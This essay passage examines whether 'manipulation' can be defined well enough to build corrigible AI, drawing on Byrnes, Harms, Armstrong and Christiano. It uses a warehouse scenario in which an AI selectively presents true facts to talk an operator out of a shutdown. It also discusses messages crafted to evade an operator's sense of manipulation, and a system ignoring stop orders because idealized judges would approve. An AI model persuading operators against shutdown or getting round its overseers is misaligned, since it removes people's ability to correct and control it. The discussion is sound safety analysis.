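The fifth case can do a lot of damage even if everything the system says is true. Suppose there are 20 relevant facts, ten for the shutdown and ten against, and each should change the odds by a factor of 1.5. Someone who knew all 20 would give even odds that the shutdown is a bad idea. If the system mentions five facts against the shutdown and the operator takes them for a fair sample, the odds against it become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and the operator is 88% sure that the shutdown is a bad idea. Disclosure would correct this error, because an operator who knew that the system would always find five such facts to mention would hardly change the odds on hearing them.

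A system can't avoid selecting facts, because it has to mention something first, but that doesn't make every selection acceptable. Some defenders of "nudges", which are subtle influences meant to improve people's choices, argue that a surgeon must describe an operation by either its 90% survival rate or its 10% death rate, so choosing the one that works better isn't manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the example of a passenger on a crowded train who can't help bumping into people, and uses this as cover to push a rival for a job out of the door. The push is wrong even though some bumping was inevitable.

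Anthropic forbids Claude to create false impressions through selective emphasis, but allows it to emphasize some facts over others out of kindness. If someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something, Claude shouldn't say that nothing could have helped, but it may point out that things look clearer in hindsight. Whether selecting facts is acceptable therefore depends on whether the selection misleads and on its purpose.

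In the warehouse, the story about the late order might be both the easiest to understand and the most likely to prevent the shutdown, so cases 4 and 5 could produce the same message. An operator who saw only the message couldn't tell which case it was, however good their concept of manipulation. A record of which messages the system considered, and how it scored them, might show this.

### A concept built on free will

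In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) offers an explanation of why the line between informing and manipulating is so hard to draw. Byrnes works on how to make AI safe if its motivations loosely resemble those of the human brain. He looked for a definition of manipulation exact enough to build into such a system and concluded there probably isn't one.

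Byrnes's argument starts with how people perceive one another. When we watch someone drink coffee, we can't predict each movement of the arm, but we can predict that the cup will reach the mouth. Byrnes thinks we treat the unpredictability as something inside the person, and explain the predictable result by saying that the person wants coffee. We treat this wanting as having no cause. We see ourselves in the same way, and feel less free when we discover a cause. For example, someone who learns that a hormone from their empty stomach makes them want food may feel a little like the hormone's puppet.

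People use these supposed starting points to decide who is responsible for an action. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the action past Ahmed to Bob's will and say Bob manipulated him. If Ahmed had known what the button did, we would have traced it only as far as Ahmed. Byrnes thinks corrigibility relies on the same idea. An AI system can prevent a shutdown by disabling the shutdown button or by talking the operator out of pressing it. Either way, people see the system's will as having replaced the operator's.

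What people want always has causes, including their biology, their circumstances and what others have told them. An observer who doesn't know these causes can treat a person's will as the final explanation of their decision. An AI system with a good enough model of the operator can't do this, because it can predict how each thing it might say would change what the operator wants. Byrnes compares this with balancing a pile of rocks. The person placing the next rock can refuse to think about the consequences, but can't let the rocks decide for themselves. The better the system's model of the operator, the less sense it makes to ask whether a decision came from the operator's own will. The everyday concept of manipulation relies on that question, so it would fail when the system was most able to manipulate.

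Byrnes considers whether a confused concept of manipulation might still work well enough. The moon seems to follow us as we walk at night, and someone with this impression can still plan spacecraft routes at NASA, but they do so by setting the impression aside and using physics. A system that planned conversations with an accurate model of the operator might set aside the concept of manipulation in the same way. Byrnes also notes that people who become good at influencing others tend to call what they do counsel or inspiration, and that bestsellers promise to teach readers how to win friends, not how to manipulate people. A system with its own goal could likewise change people's norms gradually while classifying its conduct as helpful advice.

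His account of the everyday concept is speculative, and he says it partly reflects mainstream Western culture. It also gives too much weight to predictability. A pharmacist who warns a customer that two medicines are dangerous together can predict that the customer will put one back, but is still informing the customer, not manipulating them. One commenter described deception without mentioning free will, as one party saying false or misleading things that cause another to act on false beliefs in a way that serves the first party's preferences. Another argued that "wanting" can be defined precisely using control theory, where a system wants something if it acts to reduce the gap between the current state and a target state.

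Byrnes replied that a well-defined concept can overlap with a confused one. He had meant to show only that, unlike with socks, we can't assume a definition of manipulation exists. The objections don't refute this weaker claim. The commenter's definition covers Bob's lie, but leaves open when it is acceptable to change what people want by telling them the truth.

### Rules that might replace the concept

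In 2024, Harms proposed a stopgap of penalizing an AI system for any difference between the operator's values and what they would have been if the system had done nothing. He himself called this a bad choice, because it would discourage the system even from discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought it was even worse, since plain facts can also change what a person wants.

Harms answered in the comments that the rule should protect only terminal values, meaning what people care about for its own sake. The system could tell him that a shop was closed, which would change his plan to go there. It shouldn't tell him intense stories about pigs suffering to change how much he cares about pigs. Byrnes then edited his post to say that he might have overstated the problem, though he still had no idea how to give the kind of AI he studies such an abstract goal.

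Harms's distinction keeps most ordinary advice from counting as manipulation, but it leaves a large gap. In the warehouse, the operator wants the inspection only as a way to keep the warehouse safe, so the system can prevent the shutdown by misleading the operator about the inspection's costs without changing any of the operator's terminal values. The rule would also penalize a system for protecting the operator from somebody else's manipulation, if that manipulation would have succeeded had the system done nothing.

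A different rule would make the system indifferent to what the operator ends up wanting. It would supply relevant information without selecting it to steer the operator. Byrnes thinks this matches ordinary intuitions well, but he rejects it because he wants AI systems to explain new and difficult ideas, particularly about AI safety. A good teacher notices where a student is confused and looks for a better explanation. A system indifferent to what people believe afterwards would therefore explain things badly, and changing people's beliefs also tends to change their desires.

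One commenter suggested that the system could aim for people to fully understand the evidence and arguments, but not for them to reach any particular conclusion. If they understood an argument and still rejected it out of bias, the system would not press further. This is the difference between the fourth and fifth warehouse cases, and it answers much of Byrnes's objection, because a teacher can care whether students follow a proof without caring how they vote. It would still be hard to verify that a system aimed only for understanding.

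Limits on a system's impact help less. The idea is that changing someone's goals has unusually large effects, so a system that avoids large effects will avoid manipulation. Byrnes objects that good advice can have equally large effects. A limit strict enough to stop a system from talking an operator out of a shutdown might also stop it from reporting a fault that requires one.

The system could instead follow the operator's own standards for manipulation. One commenter proposed telling it not to influence people in ways they would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases so that they could decide. Suppose the system slightly prefers a future full of pink ponies. It would have to admit that it had been describing such futures attractively, and the operator could tell it to stop. Another commenter replied that the system could search for messages that lead the operator to act in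 favour of ponies but that the operator wouldn't recognise as manipulation.

Such a message would be an adversarial example against the operator's concept of manipulation. The first commenter answered that a system whose goal was truly to avoid manipulation wouldn't look for a way around its own standard. If so, the operator's safety depends on the system's goals, and the operator's judgment alone provides little protection.

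Another reply drew on the reflection principle of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, which concerns how far people should trust their own future opinions. If P₀ is a person's present degree of belief, P₁ their later one, and A any claim, then the principle says

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r.

If you learned that you would later be 90% sure of something, you should be 90% sure of it now. This principle fails when you expect to forget things, get drunk or fall victim to gaslighting. The commenter calls a process that changes someone's opinions legitimate if that person can trust its results in this way. Many people refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't accept that way of changing what they want. Similarly, an operator could trust the beliefs they would form after reading an independent audit, but not the ones they would form after a month of tedious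 reports. The commenter admits that what makes a process legitimate is still a big question. The test also requires the operator to know what the process will be, and a manipulator would hide that.

The most interesting argument that a good definition of manipulation exists comes from a commenter. He or she suggested that any general intelligence has to break problems into smaller ones, and that the parts working on the smaller problems must not overwrite one another's goals. If so, every such intelligence needs some form of non-manipulation among its parts, and there may be a natural way to achieve it. Byrnes doubts that minds have such separate parts. When he thinks about how to dry a sweater before going out, his wish to look nice is still in the background, so he rules out methods that would shrink it. The argument gives some reason to keep looking for a definition but doesn't supply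 one.

### The loyal valet

In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Stuart Armstrong imagines a valet whose ageing employer is dividing a fortune among his grandnephews. The employer asks for the family photo albums to help him decide, but he won't have time to look through them all. The valet could change the will by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. A corrigible valet would ask what the employer wanted to base his decision on, and choose a representative set of pictures.

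Now suppose the employer says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows his employer also values flattery and could coax him into admitting it. It isn't clear whether the valet should coax him, or whether he should if that required manipulation. The question is harder if the employer wants to give the money to charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. His ideas are so vague that the valet could lead him to favour animals, health or low administrative costs, and each choice would fit something the employer already believes.

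Armstrong infers that a list of forbidden methods can't define corrigibility, because a system might be able to convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour of conversation, without threats, tricks or false statements. He concludes that we have to judge the system by comparing where the person ends up with where they should have ended up. But that requires knowing the person's true values, and a system that knew those could pursue them directly, so corrigibility would add little. Armstrong still thinks weaker forms of corrigibility can help while people are learning to build safe AI.

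Christiano replied in the comments that another option is to judge what the system is trying to do. He would ask it, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If it answered that it was trying to make him believe something, he would tell it to stop. If it lied, he could ask related questions and look for inconsistencies, so that it would have to tell more and more lies to keep its story consistent. He thinks this replaces a blurry distinction with a clear one between a system that answers honestly and one that actively deceives its operator.

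Armstrong objected that a system can mislead people with truthful answers. The valet could say that he was trying to help his employer write the will as well as possible, and that might be true. Another commenter described a system with no hidden aim. It tells Christiano that he should probably value something he currently doesn't, and offers to go through the arguments on both sides. But it gives too much weight to certain kinds of moral argument, and in trying to be clear it also becomes very persuasive. Christiano could question it for hours, get honest answers, and still come away with a mistaken value.

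Christiano accepted that this could happen. He said that a corrigible system should answer to the user as they are now, not as they were at the start, and should change the user's values only in ways the user wants. He wasn't hoping for a system that ruled out moral error. The other commenter pointed out that the standard for correcting the system would then change along with the user's values, so small errors about how users want their values to change could add up without being corrected.

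Christiano's question works well in the fifth warehouse case, where an honest answer would expose the system's aim. It doesn't help with the sincere but biased adviser, who has no hidden aim to expose. That adviser is arguably not manipulating anyone, in which case ruling out manipulation doesn't protect against it.

Formal work hasn't removed the need for such judgments. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". The word "inappropriately" separates advice from manipulation, so anyone applying this description needs an account of the difference. They formally define a variant called shutdown instructability and prove that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user.

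### What ordinary people say

The arguments so far rely mostly on invented examples and their inventors' intuitions. The nearest evidence about ordinary judgments concerns consent. Medical ethicists widely hold that a patient who is manipulated into agreeing to treatment hasn't validly consented. *Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020) reports that most laypeople think a person can consent even when deceived into it, across a range of scenarios including surgery, police searches and contracts.

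These results suggest that people may accept an agreement without asking how someone obtained it. If an AI system lied to get permission to keep running, many people might still say its operator had agreed. The results don't show that people approve of deception, because someone can believe both that a deceived patient consented and that the doctor wronged them.

Neither Byrnes nor Armstrong cites a study measuring how much people agree when they label an AI system's conduct as corrigible or manipulative. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Harms said that essentially nobody had tested his proposal to train AI systems to be corrigible and nothing else, and that there were no benchmarks, training runs or papers. It is therefore uncertain how much people would agree on cases like those in the warehouse. Their confidence that others agree with them is a poor guide, since people overestimate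 agreement even about animals.

A useful study would show people the same message with different records of how the system had chosen it. If people could tell the fourth and fifth cases apart only when they saw the records, operators would need such records too. If people still disagreed after seeing the records, more information wouldn't be enough.

### Asking for less, or asking better judges

One possible fix is to drop manipulation from the definition of corrigibility and require only that the system obey shutdown commands and be honest. But a system could obey every shutdown command while persuading its operators never to give one. Harms asked a proponent of defining corrigibility by shutdown alone how that definition fits with the requirement not to manipulate programmers.

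An honesty rule closes much of this gap if it covers misleading selections of facts as well as false statements. It would rule out Bob's lie about the button, and the fifth warehouse case whenever the selected facts left a false impression. It wouldn't rule out nagging, emotional blackmail or the sincere but biased adviser, and someone would still have to judge which omissions mislead. Nobody has measured how much harmful influence would remain, but the rule replaces many disputes about legitimacy with questions about facts.

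The other repair keeps the full concept but makes the system answer to better judges. In the 2018 discussion of whether human values fail the way classifiers do, Christiano told Dai that a system can be corrigible to anyone, and that real people in ordinary circumstances may not be the best choice. The system could instead answer to idealized versions of them, he said, or to people in some safe environment. Dai doubted that even idealized people would be perfectly safe, but thought the idea might be worth pursuing. Christiano said his own approach to training could produce such a system.

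The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, has proposed a possible way to do this. According to a commenter's summary under Byrnes's post, the system considers all the actions it could take and the future versions of the operator that would result, and takes an action only if those versions on the whole approve of it. Suppose that one of 100 equally weighted actions is to show the operator an irresistible advertisement for paperclips. The version who sees it wants a world full of paperclips. The other 99 never see it and are horrified when they learn what it would lead to, so the system doesn't show it. The operator's own later view failed as a standard because an action could change the operator's values. The proposal deals with this problem by having versions of the operator whom the advertisement hasn't influenced judge its effects.

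The result depends on how the system counts actions. If 60 of the 100 were versions of the advertisement, the advertisement would win the vote. The commenter also expected the method to go badly wrong with extremely capable systems if the method relied only on future humans. More generally, the system's prediction of what an idealized judge would say is another stand-in, and a search for approved actions can exploit its errors. Byrnes adds that it's unclear whether ideal reflection would lead a person to one definite answer, or to one we would be happy with.

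Unlike real judges, idealized ones can also give the system a reason to ignore the actual operator's order to stop, if it predicts that a wiser operator would let it continue. Byrnes asks whether a system like this would be corrigible in the present at all. Designers could limit this danger by letting the idealized judges veto attempts to influence the operator but giving them no say over shutdown. A mistake about what the judges would approve could then let through manipulation or block good advice, but it couldn't justify disobeying an order to stop.
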